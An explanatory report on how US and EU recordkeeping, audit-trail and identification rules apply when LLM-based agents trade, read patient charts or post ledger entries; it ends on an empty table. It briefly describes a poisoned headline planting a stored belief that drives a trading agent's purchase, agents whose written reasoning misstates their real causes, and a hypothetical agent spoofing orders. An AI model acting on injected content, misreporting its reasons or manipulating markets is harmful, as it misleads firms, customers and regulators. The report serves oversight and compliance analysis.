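# Recordkeeping rules in finance and healthcare when software agents act

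## What the rules ask for, and what a software agent is

US federal rules require securities firms, healthcare organisations and publicly traded companies to record what they do and who did it. A brokerage must write down each order it receives, a hospital must log activity in the systems that hold patient data, and a publicly traded company must keep accounts that match its transactions. A record here is information that a rule requires an organisation to make or keep, for a set time and in a form that someone else can inspect.

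The oldest of these rules dates from about 1940 and the newest from 2003. Congress and the regulators have amended them since, but for most of that time the actor (the person or program that carried out a logged action) was either a human being or a program that did the same thing every time it ran. Firms have now begun to use agents. An agent is software, built on a language model, that plans steps toward a goal and acts through other systems without a fixed script. It can place an order, open a patient's chart or post an accounting entry. The question is whether the records still serve their purpose when the actor is an agent.

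### Who makes the rules, and why the records exist

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets, oversees broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves. Most broker-dealers must also join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for its members and examines them, under the SEC's oversight. Two SEC rules set most of the recordkeeping requirements for broker-dealers. Rule 17a-3 lists the records that a broker-dealer must make, and Rule 17a-4 governs how it must preserve them. The eCFR's *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, the government's online text of Rule 17a-3, lists among other records a daily account of all purchases and sales, ledgers for each customer and a memorandum of every order, whether or not the firm executed it. Neither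 rule covers investment advisers, who manage money or give advice for a fee. The SEC or a state regulates them, not FINRA, and they keep records under a separate rule, so a firm's recordkeeping duties for the same trading agent can differ depending on whether it is a broker-dealer or an adviser.

These records exist so that examiners can review events afterward. The SEC's *3235-0033 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025), which justifies the paperwork required by Rule 17a-3, argues that without the records examiners "would be unable to conduct effective and efficient examinations". The SEC's *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025), which does the same for Rule 17a-4, explains that the records have to last because budgets allow regulators to examine firms and their offices only periodically, and there were 3,298 broker-dealers in August 2025. An examiner may therefore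 look at a trade years later, when the people involved have left, and a firm free to discard records could have destroyed evidence against itself by then.

In healthcare, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) makes the rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Its Security Rule covers electronic protected health information (ePHI), which is patient data stored or sent electronically. HHS's Office for Civil Rights enforces the rule under authority delegated to it in 2009. According to HHS's *Summary of the HIPAA Security Rule*, the rule binds health plans, the clearinghouses that process claims data, and providers who send standard transactions such as claims electronically. It also binds their business associates, the outside companies that handle patient data for them, and a 2009 statute made those companies directly liable for violations.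 A vendor that runs a chart-reading agent for a hospital on its own servers would ordinarily be a business associate.

In healthcare, the records protect the patient's privacy. Someone who looks at a chart without good reason changes nothing in it, so the only sign of the intrusion is in the access log, the list a system keeps of who opened, changed or exported which data, and when. The Security Rule requires a hospital to have a mechanism to "record and examine activity" in systems that hold ePHI, and to review its records of access regularly. HHS lets the hospital choose the mechanism, but the hospital has to weigh its size, its technology, the cost and the risk to patients' data.

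Listed companies must comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX), which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and the finance chief to certify each annual and quarterly report and take responsibility for internal controls, which are manual or automated steps meant to prevent or catch errors and fraud in a company's accounts. Section 404 requires management to assess those controls every year and, at larger companies, requires the outside auditor to report on that assessment. Both sections are on govinfo, the government's publishing site. SOX also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation overseen by the SEC that registers, inspects and disciplines audit firms and sets their standards. Because the PCAOB regulates auditors and not the companies they audit, its standards affect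 an agent only indirectly, when an auditor decides what evidence about the agent's work is good enough.

These rules are meant to make accounts reliable, because investors buy shares based on figures they cannot check. An older statute, section 13(b)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act, requires companies to keep books that "in reasonable detail, accurately and fairly reflect" their transactions. The section, as given in the Federal Reserve's *Periodical and Other Reports*, also requires controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorisation. "Reasonable" means whatever would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs, so the records and controls need not be perfect. Nobody at a large company checks every entry, so the officers and the auditor rely on evidence that the controls worked.

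One organisation can fall under several of these regimes. A listed hospital chain, for example, must follow HIPAA for its patient charts and SOX for its ledger.

### Three invented agents

A broker-dealer lets an agent manage part of a customer's account within written limits. The agent reads the news and checks prices, then buys 1,000 shares of a company through a service account, a login that belongs to a program and is often shared by several. No employee sees the order before it reaches the market.

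A hospital uses an agent to prepare requests for insurers to agree in advance to pay for a treatment. For each request, the agent opens the patient's chart, picks out the notes and test results that seem relevant, and drafts the form. A nurse reads the form and sends it.

A listed manufacturer has an agent that compares each supplier's invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note. If the three agree, or if the agent finds a good explanation for any difference, it posts the invoice to the ledger, and the company pays on the due date.

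The brokerage and payables cases are close to what firms are already trying. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, lists agents that execute trades and agents that run business workflows among the types FINRA members have begun to explore.

### How an agent works

An agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop. A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what text comes next. The brokerage agent's loop works as follows.

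1. The firm sets a goal, such as keeping the customer's portfolio within its limits. An ordinary program, which engineers often call the harness, puts the goal into a text together with standing instructions, any notes from earlier sessions and a list of tools. A tool is a function in another system, for example one that fetches a price or submits an order.
2. The harness sends this text to the model. This is a model call.
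3. The model returns more text. If that text contains a request for a tool, with the details filled in (fetch the latest news on this company), the harness runs the tool. This is a tool call.
4. The harness adds the result to the text.
5. The harness sends the longer text to the model again, and the next reply may request another price, an order for 1,000 shares, or nothing more. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on steps.

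The model only produces text. The harness acts on that text under whatever login the firm gave it, so the order system records that login. The model also keeps nothing from one call to the next. Beyond what it learned in training, it has only the text the harness sends, so a firm that does not save that text cannot later find out what information the agent had. The stored sequence of inputs, prompts, tool calls, results and outputs is called the agent trace. It usually also contains stated reasoning, which is the agent's written explanation of its actions and may differ from what caused them.

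FINRA (2025) defines agents as systems that plan, decide and act "without predefined rules or logic programming". That is accurate for how an agent chooses its steps but not for the whole system, because the harness is conventional code. A firm can write a rule into it that rejects any order above 1,000 shares, whatever the model returns.

A payroll run has no such open choice. The program multiplies hours by rates, subtracts tax and prints the result, and a second run on the same file gives the same pay. A common kind of classic trading algorithm splits a large order into slices and sends them out over the day in proportion to market volume. Its orders differ from day to day because the market does, but the same market data would produce the same orders, and a formula accounts for each one. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents,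 describes how firms already oversee such algorithms, for instance under European rules that require tests before deployment, controls on orders before they go out, and real-time monitoring. The line between these programs and agents is not perfectly sharp, because some trading models learned their behaviour from data and have no readable formula, though a frozen copy of one will normally still produce the same orders from the same data.

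People do not repeat themselves either, so the rules do not expect a broker to make the same decision twice and deal with people in other ways. Under Rule 17a-3 a broker-dealer keeps an employment application for each associated person (roughly, anyone who works for the firm in its securities business), covering ten years of business connections, disciplinary history and certain arrests. It also keeps a list of every internal identification code it has assigned to that person. Hospitals must train their workforce on security and punish those who break the rules. Under SOX the certifying officers must tell the auditors of any fraud by employees with a significant role in internal controls. An employee can also answer an investigator's questions from memory, and risks losing a career. None of this applies to an agent. Ruppert adds that agents lack tacit knowledge, the unwritten sense of how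 things work that employees pick up on the job.

### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

A program is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input, and stochastic if its output can vary. Language models, as firms usually run them, are stochastic because of a step called sampling.

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a score *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

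p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over all tokens *j*, and T is a setting called temperature. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Suppose, as a great simplification, that the brokerage agent's decision comes down to one token with three candidates: "buy" with a score of 2, "wait" with 1.5 and "sell" with 0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 57, 35 and 8 percent, so given the same news and prices, the agent buys on some runs and waits on others. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities are about 72, 27 and 1 percent. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of picking the token with the top score approaches 100 percent.

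Setting the temperature to zero makes a model's output easier to repeat but doesn't guarantee an exact repeat. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add a long list of numbers can change the last digits of the total. A vendor's servers process many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests can change that order. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice. In principle, a firm could get an exact repeat by keeping the model, the arithmetic and the starting point of the random draws the same, but it controls little of this when the model runs on a vendor's machines.

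Small differences also add up over a long task. If each of 20 steps came out the same 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would repeat in only about 36 percent of runs. Real steps are not independent, and an agent can place the same order or make the same ledger entry through many different sequences, so how often its decisions repeat has to be measured.

### The assumptions behind the rules

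Ren and colleagues argue that the regimes for trading algorithms and models assume that the logic is written down, that the system's state is in the firm's books, and that the same input gives the same action. A more basic assumption is that a known person or program acted. Because these are assumptions, not requirements, an agent that fails to meet one has not necessarily broken a rule. Ren and colleagues drew their three assumptions from finance, so how far they hold for patient charts or a payables ledger needs to be checked against the text of each rule.

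1. A known person or program acted. The order memorandum under Rule 17a-3 has to identify any person who entered or accepted the order on the customer's behalf, and HHS summarises the Security Rule's authentication standard as verifying that "a person seeking access" is who they claim to be. The Security Rule's definition of confidentiality is wider and already mentions "processes" beside persons. A shared service account may identify neither.

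2. Its logic is written down. Anyone with access can read the payroll program's code. No line of code lays down when the payables agent should treat a difference between invoice and order as explained. What the firm gets is the agent's own account of its reasons, and Ren and colleagues cite studies in which such accounts misstated why an agent acted or which inputs mattered.

3. Its state is in the firm's books. State is whatever a system carries over from one decision to the next. For a conventional trading system that means positions and cash, which the firm reconciles every day. An agent may also keep notes. In an example that Ren and colleagues invented, an altered headline leaves a trading agent with a stored belief that a company's outlook is good, and two days later it buys 2,000 shares. The purchase appears in the firm's books, but the belief does not.

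4. The same input gives the same action, until the firm replaces the program through a controlled change. Sampling undermines the first half of this. The second half can fail without anyone at the firm doing anything, because vendors update the models they host, and the version a firm tested may no longer be the one it is running. If the manufacturer's auditor tests the payables agent in March, the result is weaker evidence about June than the same test of a payroll program would be.

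## What counts as a record

When the brokerage agent buys 1,000 shares, it produces an agent trace far longer than the order ticket. The firm may want to save all of it, but it is a record only to the extent that a rule requires the firm to make or keep the trace.

### Records a firm must make and records it must keep

Rule 17a-3 requires a firm to create the records it lists, so the agent's purchase needs an entry in the blotter (the daily account of purchases and sales), an entry in the customer's ledger, and an order memorandum. If the firm makes recommendations to a retail customer, the eCFR text of the rule also requires a record of the information the firm collected from and gave to that customer under the SEC's best-interest rule. None of these records contains the reasoning behind a trade. Except for the names in the order memorandum, a firm can complete them for an agent's purchase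 as it would for a broker's, without looking at the trace.

Rule 17a-4 sets how long the firm must keep those records. It also covers documents that no rule requires anyone to write, which the SEC describes as other records that a broker-dealer may create or receive in the ordinary course of business. For example, a broker need not send emails, but the firm must keep any the broker sends about customers' trades. The same applies to traces. Rule 17a-3 does not require the firm to produce them, so a firm whose harness deletes them after each run has broken these rules only if the traces belonged to a category that Rule 17a-4 covers.

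The broadest category is in paragraph (b)(4) of eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*. The firm must keep originals of the communications it receives and copies of those it sends, with any approvals, if they relate to "its business as such". These include "inter-office memoranda and communications". Narrower categories could cover part of an agent's trace whether or not the trace counts as a communication. For example, the firm must keep the working papers behind its computation of net capital, the cushion of liquid assets that a broker-dealer has to hold. If an agent prepared that computation, its intermediate calculations would be working papers on any ordinary reading.

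Investment advisers follow Rule 204-2, published in eCFR's *Books and records to be maintained by investment advisers*. It also requires ledgers and order memoranda. Its paragraph on communications covers written communications on listed subjects, including advice given or proposed, movements of money or securities, and the placing or execution of orders. That paragraph doesn't contain the phrase "business as such".

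In a few places Rule 204-2 also requires a record of reasons. An adviser that recommends a particular security to ten or more people without explaining why must write a memorandum of its reasons. An adviser that votes clients' shares must keep any document it created that was material to the decision or that records the basis for it. An agent that decides how to vote would probably produce such a document every time it wrote out its reasoning. The rule has no such requirement for an ordinary purchase in a client's account, which suggests that the SEC did not intend the order records to include the reasons for each trade.

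Under FINRA's *4511. General Requirements* (2011), member firms must also keep the records that FINRA's own rules require, in a format that complies with Rule 17a-4. Where no rule sets a period, the firm keeps them for six years. The main periods are these:

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Blotters, ledgers and records of positions | Broker-dealers | Six years |
| Order memoranda, confirmations and business communications | Broker-dealers | Three years |
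| Information collected from and given to retail customers for recommendations | Broker-dealers | Six years |
| Records under FINRA's rules with no other set period | FINRA members | Six years |
| Ledgers, order memoranda and communications on the listed subjects | Investment advisers | Five years from the end of the fiscal year of the last entry |

Rule 17a-4 requires a firm to keep for eighteen months any report that checks customer accounts for unusual activity, but makes an exception that lets the firm produce the report again when a regulator requests it. If the firm has changed its system, it may run the old data through the new one and explain the changes. If it can't reproduce the report, it must hand over the parameters it used. This exception fits conventional software much better than agents, because a language model might flag different accounts the second time. A firm that uses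 one to write these reports would do better to save the originals.

### Is a prompt a communication?

The dispute over whether prompts are records began with employees who type questions into a chatbot. Diamond and Sheridan, in *AI Prompts and Responses*, imagine a compliance officer who uses a personal ChatGPT account to draft a supervisory procedure. The firm adopts the procedure, which lacks key elements, and FINRA wants to know who wrote it. The procedure is a record, since firms must keep compliance manuals until three years after they stop using them. The ChatGPT exchange is a record only if it was a communication about the firm's business.

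Neither the SEC nor FINRA has settled whether a software agent's output counts as a record. FINRA's *SEA Rule 17a-4 and Related Interpretations* (2025) lists no official interpretations under the rule's paragraph on communications. Diamond and Sheridan find good arguments on both sides.

The argument against keeping prompts compares them to search queries and software commands. It runs as follows.

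1. The paragraph covers only communications that the firm sends or receives.
2. A communication passes from one person to another.
3. A prompt goes to a program, just as a search query or a spreadsheet formula does.
4. So a prompt is not a communication, and neither is the reply.

The argument for keeping them compares a prompt to a message to a colleague.

1. The paragraph covers all communications about the firm's business, including internal memoranda.
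2. What makes a text a communication is its content and use, whatever technology carries it.
3. An employee who writes a prompt explains a problem in ordinary language and gets an answer to act on, as with a message to a colleague.
4. So the firm must keep both the prompt and the reply.

The rule refers to communications sent and received by the firm. It does not require a communication to involve two people, although the word usually implies this. Diamond and Sheridan quote FINRA's guidance on advertising, under which firms are responsible for their communications whether a human or an AI system generated them. A chatbot's answer to a customer therefore counts even though no person wrote it. In that case, however, a person outside the firm read the answer. The guidance does not show that text counts when only the person who requested it sees it.

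The SEC has given some support to the premise that content and use decide whether something is a record. Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* (2026), a law firm's review, quotes a 2001 SEC release under which the "content and audience" of a message determine whether a firm must keep it, whether it was sent on paper or electronically. This supports the argument for keeping prompts, because the technology is irrelevant, but the word "audience" supports the argument against, because it is doubtful that a program counts as one.

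Diamond and Sheridan also suggest a way around the problem. Employees of the company behind a public chatbot maintain the system and sometimes review what users type, so a prompt could count as an indirect message to them. They add that in February 2026 a federal court in New York held, in *United States v. Heppner*, that documents a defendant had produced with generative AI were not privileged. They think this is possible only if people could see the documents. This is the weakest of the arguments for keeping prompts, because a document can lose its confidentiality when its owner hands it to an outside company, whether or not anyone there reads it. An online spreadsheet also sends every formula to a company's servers, and nobody treats the formulas as messages to its staff. The argument also fails when the firm runs the model on its own machines.

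Opponents of keeping prompts make two further arguments. The first is that the phrase "business as such" limits the rule to the securities business proper, so a prompt about compliance falls outside it. Arete Wealth Management made a similar argument against the SEC, contending that the phrase was unconstitutionally vague and that some of its text messages did not concern its securities business. A federal court in Illinois rejected the argument in February 2026. The argument would not help the brokerage agent's firm anyway, because buying shares for a customer is the core of a broker-dealer's business. The second is that inter-office memoranda are the only one-sided communications in the rule, so the SEC must have meant to leave out the rest. But "including" normally introduces examples in legal drafting, and memoranda are written for someone to read.

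The text supports either reading for an employee's exchange with a chatbot. An agent complicates both comparisons because it acts on what it receives. A search engine only returns a list, whereas the brokerage agent turns an instruction into an order, more like a junior trader. Yet firms have long typed instructions into trading algorithms that then send out orders, and they account for the result through the order records. Rule 17a-3 may cover some prompts this way, since it requires a memorandum of any "instruction" to buy or sell a security as well as of each order. An employee who tells the agent to buy 1,000 shares has arguably given such an instruction, whether or not the prompt is also a communication.

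### Four cases

Suppose a broker talks to a customer by video and the meeting software writes a summary. If nobody sends the summary to anyone, it looks like a by-product of the software, and the argument for keeping it as a communication is weak. If the broker emails it to the customer or a colleague, the firm must keep the email. Even if nobody sends the summary, its content can matter. If the customer described their income and goals so that the broker could make a recommendation, and the firm recorded them nowhere else, the summary holds information that Rule 17a-3 requires. The firm must keep that information for six years, either in the summary or in the customer's file.

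The rule covers communications "sent", so a letter that a broker writes and throws away is not a record. If the broker passes the draft to a supervisor, it becomes an internal communication, and the supervisor's approval must be kept with the letter that finally goes out. When a model writes the draft, however, the broker has received it. If a reply from a model is a communication, then all six versions of a letter that a broker asked for and rejected are records, although six versions typed by the broker would not be. This odd result counts against the broadest form of the comparison between a model and a colleague. Rule 204-2 similarly covers advice that an adviser only proposes to give, but only in communications that the adviser sends or receives.

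Suppose the firm splits the brokerage agent in two. A research agent writes to a trading agent that a company's outlook has improved and that the customer's account has room for 1,000 shares, and the trading agent buys them. If two employees had exchanged this message, it would be an inter-office communication about the firm's business, and the firm would have to keep it for three years. But no person sent or read it, and computer systems at brokerages have always passed data to each other without anyone filing it as correspondence, so the better reading of the current text is probably that the firm need not keep it. The result also depends on how the system is built, because the same deliberation could take place inside a single model call, with no message at all. A firm that replaced two traders with two agents could lawfully end up with less evidence of why it bought the shares than it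 had before.

The rules are even less likely to cover the document that led to the order. In the example from Ren and colleagues, an altered headline causes a purchase two days later. If an analyst emails the firm, the email is a communication received, and the firm must keep it. A web page that an agent fetches is more like the newspaper on a broker's desk, which firms have never had to file. Rule 204-2 even exempts unsolicited market letters and similar material that circulates to the general public. But a web page may change within the hour, while a library may still have the newspaper years later, and nobody can ask the agent what it read. The copy of the headline in the trace is probably the most useful item for explaining the purchase, and the one the rules are least likely to protect.

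### What FINRA has suggested

*GenAI*, the generative AI chapter of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, lists what firms thinking about such tools "may want to consider". One item is ongoing monitoring of prompts, responses and outputs, which "may include storing prompt and output logs for accountability and troubleshooting". The same item mentions tracking which model version the firm used and when, and having people check the outputs. For agents, FINRA adds that firms may wish to consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions.

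FINRA's suggestion that firms store prompts is part of a broader suggestion about monitoring. It gives no retention period, doesn't classify logs under Rule 17a-4, and doesn't create a duty to store every prompt. FINRA does state that its rules and the securities laws continue to apply when firms use generative AI, and that this use can raise recordkeeping questions, but it doesn't answer them. The suggestion matters more for supervision. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system, and a firm that lets an agent trade and saves nothing about its decisions would find it hard to show that anyone was supervising them.

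### The cost of keeping everything

The best argument for requiring firms to keep a wide range of material comes from the purpose of the rules. Diamond and Sheridan point out that prompts and replies can reveal what a firm intended and how carefully it checked, and that a firm free to discard them could hide shortcuts from examiners. The argument is stronger for agents, because an agent has no memory of its own that an examiner could question. But a rule's purpose does not by itself determine what its text covers. Phone calls between traders would be just as revealing, yet the communications paragraph mentions only the recordings that the swaps rules require.

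A large firm can afford to log the complete input to every model call. Suppose, with invented figures, that the brokerage agent starts each task with 5,000 tokens of text, makes 20 model calls and adds 2,000 tokens at each step. Because the harness sends the whole text again with each call, the log for one task comes to 480,000 tokens, or about 1.9 megabytes at four bytes per token. At 10,000 tasks a day, the logs for three years of 250 trading days would take up about 14 terabytes. Storing each piece of text only once would take less than a tenth of that. Finding the relevant run years later and paying people to read it costs more than storage.

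Keeping records also creates risk in litigation, because opponents can demand documents that a firm has kept, including those it had no duty to keep. *Heppner* suggests that conversations with a chatbot about a legal problem will not be protected. Traces are particularly risky because an agent may write out a bad idea, such as buying for the firm ahead of a customer's order, and then reject it. A claimant would quote that line, and the firm would have to explain that a model produces many sentences it doesn't act on, and that its stated reasoning may not be what caused the trade. But an accurate trace may also clear the firm.

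The trace is also a new store of sensitive data, because it holds a copy of whatever the agent read. For a brokerage account, that may include the customer's holdings, income and tax number. FINRA warns that agents working with sensitive data may unintentionally store or disclose it. If the firm treats the log as a required record, it can't simply delete this data, because Rule 17a-4 requires storage that prevents erasure or preserves the means to re-create the original. If someone breaks into the log, the firm must document the intrusion and its response, and keep that documentation for three years.

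These costs are a reason not to keep everything for the same length of time, but they are hardly a reason to delete the traces of runs that ended in an order. A firm could keep those traces in full for as long as it keeps the order memorandum, keep whatever its agents send to people as it keeps other correspondence, and delete the rest after a few months. Current rules don't require this division, and a firm that chose it would still be taking a risk, because it is unsettled whether the deleted prompts were communications. Diamond and Sheridan advise firms with a low tolerance for compliance risk to be stricter, and to consider limiting staff to approved tools that retain every prompt and response.

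### The industry's proposal

The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a trade association for broker-dealers, investment banks and asset managers, wants the SEC to settle the matter the other way. Its letter of 15 October 2025, *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules*, followed a long enforcement campaign over "off-channel" messages, which are business messages that employees sent through personal phones and apps and that their firms did not archive. By SIFMA's count, the SEC brought more than 90 cases and imposed over $2.2 billion in penalties. SIFMA objects that firms received no credit for honest efforts to comply, and that the cases revealed no violations other than failures to keep messages or similar administrative faults.

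SIFMA argues for narrower retention partly on historical grounds. It says the rules originally covered formal written communications and deliberately left out oral ones. People now type much of what they once said in short phone calls, so the duty has grown greatly without anyone deciding that it should. For broker-dealers, SIFMA would limit the duty to messages about the securities business. Gibson Dunn's *SIFMA Asks the SEC to Significantly Reduce Recordkeeping Obligations* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that these would be written messages to customers or among registered staff, involving at least one person who must be registered. SIFMA would also drop the phrase "business as such", set a uniform three-year retention period and protect firms with reasonable policies even if they lose a particular message. Supervisory duties would not change.

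The letter also lists materials that would not count as communications, including AI-generated meeting summaries and "any inputs into and outputs from any artificial intelligence platforms or tools". SIFMA argues that these do not pass between natural persons and do not go to or come from customers, investors or other firms. That reasoning is sound for a spreadsheet formula, and it would settle the case of the two agents. But the exclusion is broader than this reasoning supports, since an email that an agent writes and sends to a customer is also an output of an AI tool. The SEC would need to make clear that such an email stays within the rule.

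Even with that repair, the proposal would treat human and automated trading differently. A firm would still have to keep messages in which two registered traders discussed whether to buy the 1,000 shares, but not the same discussion between two agents. SIFMA can fairly reply that firms would be free to keep more and that supervisors may need them to. But the recordkeeping rules exist so that each firm doesn't decide for itself what evidence to keep.

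### The SEC's plans

The Investment Company Institute (ICI), which represents funds, and the Investment Adviser Association have also asked the SEC to update Rule 204-2, in a joint letter announced in ICI's *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026). According to Proskauer (2026), another law firm, the regulatory agenda that the SEC published on 7 July 2026 includes one item to clarify "business as such" in Rule 17a-4 and another to amend Rule 204-2, each with an expected date of October 2026. Sidley notes that the SEC labelled both items "deregulatory", which suggests narrower duties, and that the SEC has never defined "business as such". ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported that the SEC might remove the phrase.

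October has passed, and the SEC appears to have published neither proposal by early December 2026. It has acted on other items from the same agenda, proposing to rescind its rule on advisers' political contributions (SEC, 2026). Shaw (2026), in *SEC seeks to ease advisors' custody burdens with discretionary trading*, reported on 2 October that the SEC had also proposed changes to the rules on custody of client assets. The delay may mean little, since Proskauer says most practitioners do not regard the agenda's dates as meaningful. In any case, a proposal would not change any firm's duties until the SEC had taken comments and adopted a final rule.

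Gibson Dunn thinks SEC chairman Paul Atkins may be receptive to SIFMA's ideas, but that others at the agency may resist, partly because it completed a formal rulemaking to modernise Rule 17a-4 as recently as October 2022. Diamond and Sheridan consider large penalties over unsaved prompts unlikely under the current administration. A firm that deletes prompts now still takes a risk, because it must keep a business message sent in December 2026 until December 2029, when a different administration will be in office.

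A clearer definition of "business as such" would help firms with compliance prompts and messages about running late. It would do little for the brokerage agent, whose text is about buying and selling securities and so would count as business under any definition. For that agent, the unsettled term is "communications", which the agenda item does not mention, at least as Proskauer and Sidley describe it.

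## Who acted: the name in the log

A firm can keep every order ticket and trace and still be unable to tell an examiner who bought the 1,000 shares, because the question has four possible answers. The actor is the software agent. The login is the account the agent used to access the order system, here a service account. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, here the firm and, through it, the customer. The responsible person is the human who must answer for the result, perhaps the broker in charge of the customer's account.

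When a broker enters an order for a client, the same person acts, holds the login and is responsible, so one name in one field covers all three roles. When a software agent enters the order, the roles are no longer all held by one person. Securities rules, futures exchanges, European law and HIPAA each require some of these names, but they leave out different ones.

### The order memorandum

The eCFR text of Rule 17a-3(a)(6) requires the order memorandum to show the account, which identifies the customer, and the identity of each associated person, "if any", responsible for that account. The memorandum must also identify any other person who entered or accepted the order on the customer's behalf. If the customer entered the order on an electronic system, a note of that fact is enough.

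The SEC added these fields to help regulators determine more efficiently whether particular individuals are breaking the rules on sales practices (FINRA, *Notice to Members 01-80*). An examiner who suspects a broker of making excessive trades to earn commissions can pull the broker's tickets and count the trades.

The Securities Exchange Act defines a person as a human being, a company or a government body, which excludes software. When an agent buys shares, the firm therefore enters the name of the broker responsible for the account on the order memorandum, and marks the order as discretionary if the firm, not the customer, decided to buy. If no other person handled the order, the memorandum is complete, even though it doesn't show that an agent chose the shares.

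The term "associated person" excludes anyone whose work is solely clerical or ministerial, but the field for whoever entered the order covers any person. The firm therefore has to identify on the ticket a clerk who keyed in someone else's decision, but not a software agent that made the decision.

Arguably, the employee who started the agent entered the order through it, just as a broker enters an order by clicking a button. This view is reasonable when the employee tells the agent to buy 1,000 shares of a named company, but much less so when the employee set the portfolio's limits in March and the agent picked the shares in June.

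Some order systems will fill the field with the service account's code. FINRA allows a code on the ticket in place of a name if the firm can identify the person who entered the order to regulators, for example from a companion record. When an agent enters the order through a service account, no such person exists, only the people who built the agent, started it or were supposed to watch it.

If an order system can't accept a second name, the same paragraph lets the firm leave it off the ticket and keep a separate record that identifies the other people. A firm is free to do the same for programs, with a record that links each order number to an agent, its version and the employee in charge that day, but the rule doesn't require it.

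The rule requires even less when a firm trades with its own money. For a trade with another dealer, paragraph (a)(7) requires the price and, where feasible, the time, but no name. If one employee told another to make the trade, paragraph (a)(6) would require a separate memorandum of that instruction, but an agent that decides alone receives no instruction.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The order memorandum stays in the firm's files until someone asks for it, but exchanges and broker-dealers also report their orders in shares and listed options to a central database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), they report when they receive, originate, route, change, cancel or execute an order. Each firm gives the order an identifier, and the CAT's operator, a FINRA subsidiary, links the identifiers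 into one history. In 2024 the CAT took in 154 trillion events. Because it includes orders that never led to a trade, regulators use it to investigate spoofing, in which a trader misleads others about demand by placing orders and cancelling them before they execute.

The CAT identifies customers by code. In January 2026 the SEC approved an amendment that ended the collection of customer and account information and let the exchanges eliminate names, addresses and years of birth, including those of authorised traders. The change was meant to protect privacy, but a regulator who traces a suspicious pattern to a firm and a customer code must now ask the firm who the customer is. An older request system, the electronic blue sheets, returns the customer's name and the number of the registered representative (the broker), but only for trades that executed. Neither system identifies the software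 that chose the order, so if an agent spoofed, the investigator would depend on whatever the firm had chosen to log.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the CAT from the exchanges and FINRA. The proposal would rescind Rule 613, under which they run the system, and adopt a new Rule 17a-26 (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Exchanges and broker-dealers would report substantially the same information to the SEC or its designee, and Congress would pay for the system. The proposal is therefore unlikely to add a separate field for agents, but the public can ask for one in comments, which are due by 25 January 2027 (Legis1, 2026, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*).

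The proposal's rules on clocks could matter more for agents. Firms would have to keep most business clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, check them before the market opens and during the day, and keep the synchronisation logs for at least three years. Clocks used only for manual order events and allocation reports could be off by up to a second. Accurate clocks help a firm match an order to the trace of the agent that placed it, which becomes necessary when several agents share a login.

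### Markets with a place for the algorithm

Futures exchanges and European regulators dealt with automated trading years ago, in opposite ways. CME Group runs four US futures exchanges on an electronic platform called Globex. Since June 2011, every Globex order has had to carry a marker showing whether it was entered manually or automatically, according to the company's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator (FIX Tag 1028)* (2012). A notice with the same title (2019) replaced that one from January 2020.

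Each order also carries an operator ID. When a computer system generates orders without human intervention, CME Group's *CME Globex Operator ID Requirements* (2020) requires the ID of the person who is responsible for the system and actively monitoring it at that moment. That person typically starts and stops strategies and adjusts their settings. If a colleague takes over at six o'clock, orders after six carry the colleague's ID. Several people who monitor a system together may share a team ID, but a new shift needs a new one, and the trader who funds the system and oversees decisions about it can't be listed as head trader on every shift. The clearing firm must be able to identify immediately who is behind an ID on the accounts it carries on a disclosed basis, and must keep the history for five years.

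This guarantees that an automated order can be traced to a person who was monitoring it, but it does not identify the program. One person may run any number of automated systems, as long as they can monitor them effectively, and may send all the orders under one ID. Trading Technologies' *CFE ATS Operator ID FAQ* describes a variation at the Cboe Futures Exchange. An automated strategy there needs an ID that is different from the ordinary operator ID and unique to the individual running it, though one ID may be enough for a team that monitors a single strategy across shifts.

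The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), which took effect in January 2018, requires investment firms to identify algorithms as well as people in their trade reports. One field identifies the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision, when the firm trades for itself or has discretion over a client's money. Another identifies the person or algorithm that determined how to execute the trade, for instance on which venue. The regulation requires this because, according to its preamble, persons or algorithms that make these decisions "may be responsible for market abuse". The firm must assign each algorithm a designation that is unique to its "set of code or trading strategy", use it consistently and never reuse it for another algorithm.

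It is unclear what counts as the set of code for an agent. If the vendor replaces the language model overnight, the agent may choose different shares even though the firm's harness and its strategy of keeping portfolios within their limits are unchanged. A cautious firm would assign a new designation whenever the model version, the standing instructions or the list of tools changed. But a firm that changes its prompts every week would then report a new algorithm every week, and a regulator would struggle to follow one agent's behaviour over a year. The firm could solve this by giving each version its own designation and keeping a table that groups the versions by agent.

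The three systems would record the same agent quite differently:

| Record | The agent decides and places the order | The agent recommends and an employee places the order |
|---|---|---|
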